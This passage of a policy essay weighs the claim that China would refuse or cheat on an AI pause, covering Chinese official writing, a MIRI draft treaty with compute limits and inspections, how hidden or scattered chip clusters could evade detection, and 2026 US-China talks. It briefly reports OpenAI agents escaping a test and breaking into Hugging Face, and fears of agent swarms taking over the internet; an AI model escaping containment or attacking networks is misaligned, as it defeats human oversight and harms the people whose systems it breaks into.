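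Some Chinese writers want stronger measures. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system of AI development"), published in the People's Daily on 1 December 2026, Zhang Hongshi (张洪石) calls for entry controls on high-risk AI, continuous monitoring, and people ready to take over when a system fails. Zhang also wants safety requirements to apply at every stage from development to retirement, which would close the gap in the 2023 rules. Zhang runs a provincial academy of social sciences, so the article is a suggestion and not a government plan.

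More powerful officials have other priorities. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six major AI risks in the CAC's journal. He put threats to political, institutional and ideological security first, such as "hostile forces" using AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply, and cyber threats second. Martin (2026) gives a translation in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Puel (2026) concludes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, an introduction to a French translation, that the party worries most about AI weakening its control of politics.

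A government can fear both rumours and loss of control over AI, and some precautions help against both. An AI agent that officials can trace and switch off is less useful to a dissident and less dangerous if it misbehaves. But most of China's binding AI rules concern content, and teaching a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects does very little to keep a superintelligence under control.

### The Qiushi article

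On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an article that went further than the security minister had. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes the article and the reactions to it, and notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

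Some Chinese readers read the key phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" ends in *baozha*, the word for a bomb going off, whereas *baofa* can describe anything that breaks out suddenly. This wording makes it less certain that the article meant recursive self-improvement in particular, but it doesn't affect the warning about human survival.

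Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches, and officials read it to learn how the party wants them to think. But it also prints essays by scholars, which aren't instructions, so others may read the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

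*Qiushi*'s publisher has printed quite different opinions this year. In June, *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* ran an essay by Yang Jianlei (杨建磊) as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?", 2026). Yang described AI as a tool of production without a mind of its own, and warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement.

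A month later, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published an article that took the danger more seriously. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言) explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Zhong reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and wrote that more and more people regarded the risk as real. But Zhong insisted that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer, and criticised the European Union for rules that hold back innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

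The November article therefore strengthened the warning without changing the advice. The commentary on the CAC's website had already used similar words about human survival, but now this concern of technical regulators had reached the party's leading journal of theory. This is good evidence that officials may now discuss extinction openly, but much weaker evidence of whether they would give up any AI development to prevent it.

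Chinese scientists had already been discussing the risk in public. In January, the People's Daily printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue with the AI researcher Zeng Yi (曾毅). In July, Zeng told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and cause their extinction, according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report by the news site Guancha (观察者网).

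### Laboratories that want AI to build AI

The leaders of some Chinese laboratories talk openly about recursive self-improvement, which the third edition of the framework lists as a danger. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither remark shows that the companies can do it, and Z.AI's next big model is already late because of American restrictions on chips and copying. But companies this exposed to regulators probably wouldn't advertise the goal if they expected trouble over it.

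jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. That would explain why they speak about self-improvement so calmly. Someone who expects AI to level off at about human ability would see a model that trains itself mainly as a way to save on researchers. The danger doesn't depend on what the company expects, however. If self-improving AI can run out of control, it can do so in a laboratory that only wanted to cut costs.

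Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the small programs that make AI chips run efficiently. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu expected AI to match that work within six months to a year. Liu wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," reasoning that slacking off, or even sabotaging the training of a model, would achieve nothing because other companies would develop theirs anyway.

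This is the China objection from the Chinese side. Liu also feared a future in which Anthropic controlled the best AI, and thought everyone should have open and cheap access to it. The blog gives one engineer's view, not the policy of a company or government. But if people in both countries keep developing AI because they expect the other side to, the behaviour each side cites as proof is partly a response to its own.

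### Factories or superintelligence

The government's published plans are mostly about using AI. Its "AI+" policy of August 2025 set a target for new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy set no comparable date for AGI. The latest five-year plan makes AI use one of its main development strategies, and local governments offer AI businesses money and cheaper rent.

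Official commentary has the same emphasis. *让人工智能技术潜力更好转化为生产率增长* (2026) ("Turning AI's technical potential into productivity growth"), published on *Qiushi*'s website in November, argues that AI's economic value will depend less and less on how fast its abilities improve and more on how much it raises productivity. Much of the article is about helping small firms that can afford to use a model but don't know how to reorganise their work around it. The economist Tian Xuan (田轩) made a similar point in the People's Daily in October, writing in *让智能经济更好激发新动能* (2026) ("Letting the intelligent economy create new momentum") that the value of AI must ultimately appear in workshops' accounts and factories' output.

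These articles are good evidence of what the government asks officials and companies to do. They are weaker evidence of its ultimate aims, because China has good reason to stress applications while it is short of chips, and might talk more about frontier AI if it could buy all the chips it wanted. In the June essay, Yang admits that foreign suppliers still control high-end training chips and praises China's factories and electricity as strengths to build on. Yang also complains that Chinese researchers usually follow breakthroughs made elsewhere and wants them to start leading.

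Chinese leaders also want to be ahead in scientific research. *《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革* (2026), which introduces a *Qiushi* article on AI in research, describes the major powers as competing for leadership in science and says China is seeking to overtake them "asymmetrically", by using different strengths. An AI that makes scientific discoveries faster could also speed up research on AI. So even without a plan to build superintelligence, the state has reasons to fund some of the work that would lead to it.

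Official support for open models creates a different problem, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026) ("Building a global open-source AI ecosystem together"), another commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, argues that poor countries can't afford to train large models or keep paying for closed ones. Meng adds that openness helps with safety, because Hugging Face's engineers used a Chinese open model to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on closed models got in the way. Both arguments are reasonable for today's systems, but if a Chinese laboratory released a dangerous model, Chinese regulators couldn't control it either.

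Outsiders know much less about what the state itself is building. The People's Liberation Army certainly wants AI. In November its newspaper argued that China has no choice but to compete for first place in military AI (中国军网, *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, "Striving to be first in the race for intelligent technology", 2026). The article discusses targeting, drones and command systems but not AGI, and it criticizes some units for using new equipment with old habits.

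That silence proves little, since a newspaper wouldn't announce a secret project. The public record doesn't show whether the army or the security services are trying to build superintelligence, how many chips they have, or whether anyone independent reviews their systems. The 2023 rules wouldn't cover a secret project, because it would offer no service to the public. Because chips are scarce, a state project at the scale of the largest American training runs would probably have to take computing power from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose engineers would likely notice. A smaller project that copied a company's finished model would be much easier to hide.

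### How to read the evidence

The best reason to think China might accept limits is that the Communist Party dislikes anything it can't control, and has sacrificed growth for control before. Asia Society recounts how the authorities blocked the stock market listing of Jack Ma's company Ant Financial after he criticised them, put the ride-hailing company Didi through a long security review, and dismantled much of the private tutoring industry. Investors lost enormous sums. The party should be even less willing to tolerate a machine that could seize power than it was to tolerate defiant billionaires. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, which is also what someone who feared extinction would want.

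But those crackdowns all hit domestic companies, and none required China to fall behind a foreign rival in a technology its leaders consider vital. The party's wish for control also gives it a reason to want to control the strongest AI itself. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told The Guardian that AI is a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after years of catching up.

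Those who think China will go at full speed can also quote its leaders. In the same July speech, Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that must run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website named after that line, says that "stability without speed is stagnation", while speed without stability is recklessness. The government has also rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

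Both readings fit most of the evidence, because the government seems to want fast development that it can control. It has shown with chatbots that it can make companies wait for approval. But the rules described here don't limit the size of the models a company may train or how far it may automate its own research. The claim that China would race without restraint is therefore wrong about products and, so far, roughly right about the development of frontier models.

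An American government planning a unilateral halt should assume that Chinese laboratories would continue as fast as their chips and their access to American models allow. The Chinese record is more encouraging for a mutual pause, but how much so depends on the trust required. With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use, each country needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will hold back, and just over two years of official warnings about loss of control might justify that much confidence. They don't come close to justifying the 80% that Grace's figures require. A Chinese rule that made companies get approval before a large training run would be much stronger evidence than another article in *Qiushi*, because the companies would have to give something up.

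## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

Astral Codex Ten notes that most people who campaign for a pause want China to pause too, under a treaty. That leaves the objection's fourth claim, that China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

Researchers at MIRI also think an American halt would achieve little by itself. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want an agreement that starts with the United States and China and spreads to every other country.

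### A draft treaty

Four of those researchers drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would make up its executive council at first, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders generally couldn't buy them.

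The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test for that, and before a model is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. The rules therefore limit how many computing operations developers can use to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
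| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that lower level by mid-2025, and people could keep using them under the ban.

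Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a declared building open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. The threshold fits the training limits because 16 H100s, running at a realistic speed, take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster below the threshold could therefore reach the lower limit but would struggle to reach the upper one.

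The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to about a third each year. If it falls by a factor of *g* a year, the time until a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations can do what takes 10²⁶ today is

years = ln 100 / ln *g*

If *g* stayed at its historical rate of 3, the limit would be a hundred times too loose after about four years. If restrictions on research reduced *g* to 1.5, that would take eleven years, and at 1.2 it would take twenty-five. If the limit were lowered to keep up, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters, so the draft bans work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while allowing research on particular uses such as medical diagnosis.

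The agreement would have no end date. Governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, but MIRI thinks reaching that point could take decades. Its researchers acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign.

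### What inspectors could see

Chip production is the easiest part to watch. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to a declared data centre. They would also need access to China's growing chip industry. Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty that China had signed, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI suggests doing the same for chips.

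Finding the chips that companies already own would be harder. The biggest data centres can be identified by their size and electricity use, and MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. To find smaller sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and police searches.

The table below shows what a party cheating on an agreement could do with a hidden cluster, using MIRI's assumptions about chip speed. By 2025, some of the largest models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to outside estimates.

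| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ | MIRI's view of how hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A cluster small enough to escape notice could break the 10²⁴ limit but would need years to match the largest training runs of 2025. That is encouraging for a treaty signed soon, as long as training methods don't improve much.

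Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so linking them with slow cables would make it very hard to train new models but still let people use existing ones. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure heat and power, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Chips that reported their own use would need fewer visits, but they would probably take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

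### What they could miss

A country could spread its computing power across many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would each be small enough to escape monitoring, but together they would have 1,600 chips. If linking them over long distances didn't slow training, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. Linking them would slow training somewhat, but better methods would reduce the loss, so the draft bans research into training on scattered chips.

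Research is harder to monitor than hardware because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. MIRI's researchers estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. Governments could interview those people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Under the draft, governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures might work for well-known researchers at private companies, but much less well for a team inside a Chinese or American military laboratory.

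A bigger problem has developed since MIRI wrote the draft, because AI models now do a growing share of AI research. As of August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to help much with building superintelligence, so they focused on preventing new training. They warned that checking what finished models were doing would be much harder. A country could obey every limit on training while thousands of copies of a permitted model looked for better training methods, and an inspector monitoring power and cables might mistake this for ordinary use. A treaty signed today would need some way to check what models are being used for, which companies and armies would be very reluctant to allow.

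The draft's inspection rules also have a gap, because either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. A member that suspects a secret site can request a "challenge inspection", and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval, but the council acts by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The other side would still learn something from a veto, and each country would keep its own satellites and spies, but a veto could also give a cheating country months to argue.

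How long a secret project takes also affects whether anyone catches it. If inspectors have a chance *c* of finding it in any year and it needs *y* years, the chance that it finishes unseen is

(1 − *c*)^*y*

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 40% chance each year of finding a cluster of 1,000 chips. The cluster would need about 3.2 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it would have a 19% chance of finishing undetected. A cluster of 10,000 chips is easier to find but needs only about four months, so it would have a 48% chance of finishing undetected even if inspectors had a 90% chance each year of finding it. If the country also needed a year to build the site, and inspectors were as likely to notice the construction, that chance would fall to 5%. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of catching a country that starts from nothing, but a much smaller chance of catching one that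 hid its chips before it signed.

### Two missile treaties

Treaties on nuclear missiles are the closest precedents for inspections between rivals. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to MIRI's commentary, the two sides checked on each other through hundreds of inspections in the first few years and by sharing almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during tests. Both sides met the limits by the 2001 deadline, and the treaty stayed in force until it expired in 2009.

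The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed about 2,700 of them. But inspections ended in 2001, and according to the American government, Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the violation, and in 2025 it announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits.

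Inspections alone don't explain the difference. The INF inspectors visited old missile factories and bases, so they might have missed a new missile even if inspections had continued, and relations between the United States and Russia had become much worse. But START I kept its inspectors until the end, and it limited large objects that people could count. AI chips can also be counted, unlike training methods and finished models.

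The INF case is more worrying for AI because the United States reacted so slowly. About a decade passed between the first alleged tests and the American withdrawal. That delay wasn't catastrophic because a few extra missiles don't decide a war, but a secret AI project could finish in months. A pause would need permanent inspections and a response to cheating agreed in advance, since governments wouldn't have years to work one out.

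### Enforcement by threat

Under the draft treaty, members would first respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, Article XII lets members sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of war. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

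Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* called for governments to track all sales of AI chips, launch air strikes on rogue data centres, and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He was writing about states enforcing an international agreement, but some readers thought he was encouraging individuals to commit violence. His defenders argue that every law ultimately depends on force, and that a clear threat might never have to be carried out.

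Whether such a strike makes sense depends heavily on the odds. If it had a 10% chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity, the expected loss would be 5% of humanity. That is far less than the expected loss from a data centre with a 50% chance of killing everyone, but more than the loss from one with a 1% chance. The strike might also fail, because bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, and the attacked country might rebuild in secret. Intelligence reports can also be wrong, as they were about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

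In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue that deterrence can work without a treaty. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if necessary, so no country would try. They think the great powers are already in this situation because AI projects are so easy to disrupt. They want governments to make the threat clearer and build data centres away from cities.

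Critics doubt that a country would know when to attack a rival's AI project. It can watch bombers take off, but AI improves in many small steps, and no single step looks worth a war. Developers could also spread their work over many sites and protect it better. A treaty would help with the first problem, since a training run above an agreed limit is a much clearer reason to act than an impression that a rival is getting too far ahead.

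China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so threats of force between them are much less credible than threats against a small country. Each could more safely threaten to start racing again. China would have reason to take that threat seriously, because the United States has several times as much computing power and the draft lets countries keep their chips. But the threat only works if Americans notice cheating in time.

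### From a petition to a hotline

The steps the two countries took in 2026 fell far short of MIRI's draft. In May, Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit. By July, officials were planning the first US-China AI talks of Trump's current presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

In "Pacing the Frontier", a petition published the same month, AI workers asked the US government for tools to control the speed of AI development. The signatories didn't promise to stop working, and the government had no obligation to answer. A blogger supported the petition in *We Should Slow Down* (2026) and worried that competition and debt would push the leading companies to go too fast.

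Senior people at the companies soon said much the same. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped the laboratories would slow down voluntarily until they agreed on safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

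On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had doubted that authoritarian countries would ever stop developing AI, but he now gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he feared a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

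He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

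Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

A year or two is longer than the American lead, which is probably four to nine months, so Amodei's plan needs either China's cooperation or some way to hold China back. He asked for both. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.

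China's commerce ministry replied that the essay was more proof of America's pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, told the Global Times that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. In Stan's account, the Chinese critics mostly attacked the chip controls and Anthropic's motives. They neither argued against a slowdown on equal terms nor offered one.

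Two weeks later, Xi visited Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet that said the countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also open a channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. The dialogue's name is misleading, because the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

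The agreement committed the governments to talk but didn't limit training, chips or research. Berkowitz notes that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News reported that both governments confirmed the channel and would speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

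A hotline could be useful even without a pause. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The hotline would also give officials practice in sharing technical facts. But it would not prohibit either government from secretly building superintelligence.

### Guardrails in Shenzhen

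In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first and companies can build it safely. He welcomed the hotline but still wanted Washington to maintain export controls. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. If Congress passed it, the law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

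Amodei is more confident that companies can make AI safe than that governments can enforce a halt. Nobody has done either before, and he doesn't show why enforcing a halt should be so much harder. His embedded evaluators might help with enforcement. MIRI's draft would put American and Chinese auditors inside risky organisations, which will be easier to imagine if evaluators learn to monitor American companies without leaking their secrets.

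Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but hadn't gone into a definition. Without a definition or a published list of guardrails, the phrase commits neither country to anything an inspector could check.

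EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that Trump thought regulation could hamper innovation and that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Trump's position doesn't quite contradict the guardrails, because a president can oppose worldwide rules and still make a deal with one rival. But he would have to change his mind a great deal to accept anything like MIRI's technical body.

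The most specific promise came out a day later, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work. The promise would also be very hard to verify, since an officer who approves every target in two seconds would still count as involved. And it only covers how armies use AI, so both countries could keep it while racing to build superintelligence.

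### Choosing what to limit

Companies and commentators have proposed simpler limits than MIRI's. Before Xi's September visit, Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggested that the two countries negotiate a cap on new data centre capacity, measured in gigawatts. It argued that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of computing power, so even a crude cap would cause a significant delay. Satellites can detect large construction sites and power lines, so each country could check the other's compliance without entering its laboratories. But the cap wouldn't stop companies from installing more efficient chips in existing data centres or improving their training methods. It would suit a first agreement between countries that don't trust each other, because each would have to reveal very little.

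OpenAI's leaders want to limit ability more directly. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

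perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Laboratories would therefore need permission to go below the limit. Such a limit is attractive partly because developers can predict a model's perplexity fairly well before training it. Research led by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, showed in 2020 how smoothly perplexity improves as developers add computing power. MIRI proposed limiting computing operations because it thought nobody could make such predictions about dangerous abilities.

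Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

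A treaty would make these weaknesses worse. Inspectors would need access to each unreleased model and to a secret test text that its developers hadn't trained it on. Counting chips measures danger less accurately, but is much easier to do in a rival's country. The two companies' exchange so far hasn't committed either company to slowing down, but it is still useful because governments can't negotiate a limit until somebody has worked out how to measure it.

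### Whether China would refuse or cheat

People who expect China to refuse can make a good case from this record. Xi's calls for human control haven't required China to give anything up, and even the *Qiushi* article on threats to human survival contained no call to slow AI development. Chinese officials see chip controls as an attempt to keep their country behind, and they may suspect that a pause would be another such attempt. After three summits in a year, the two governments had only a hotline, a dialogue and some undefined guardrails.

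But no American government has offered China a mutual pause, so nobody knows how it would answer, and it was Trump who rejected global rules on 19 November. China would also have something to gain from a treaty like MIRI's, because a common ceiling on training would constrain the leading country more than the one behind. It would probably demand an end to some chip controls in return. Washington could find that hard to accept, since scarce chips make Chinese cheating harder and more expensive. It is therefore plausible that China would refuse a deal that kept all the current controls, but nobody has tested whether it would refuse one on equal terms.

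The prediction of cheating has better precedents, including the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a Chinese whistleblower would take a terrible risk. Still, signing a treaty doesn't require the United States to believe that China is honest. If China tries to cheat with probability *q*, and the other side catches and stops a share *v* of attempts in time, the chance that China holds back or is made to is

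*t* = 1 − *q*(1 − *v*)

With Grace's figures for a 50% risk of extinction, restraint is worthwhile when *t* is above 80%. If there is an even chance that China would try to cheat, inspections must stop more than 60% of attempts to meet that threshold. If China is certain to try, they must stop more than 80%. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, stopping about 11% would be enough even if China were certain to try.

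People who distrust China completely could still support a treaty if they trusted the inspectors. For very large training runs, 80% looks achievable within a few years, because there are few chip makers and the data centres are so large. It doesn't look achievable for research that a permitted model does inside a permitted data centre, and that kind of cheating is becoming more useful every month. The claim that China would cheat is therefore a strong objection to a treaty signed this winter, when hardly any of the inspection system exists, but it is also a reason to start building that system now. The two governments could begin by each letting the other's inspectors into one large data centre, which would reveal far more about China's willingness to cooperate than another summit statement.
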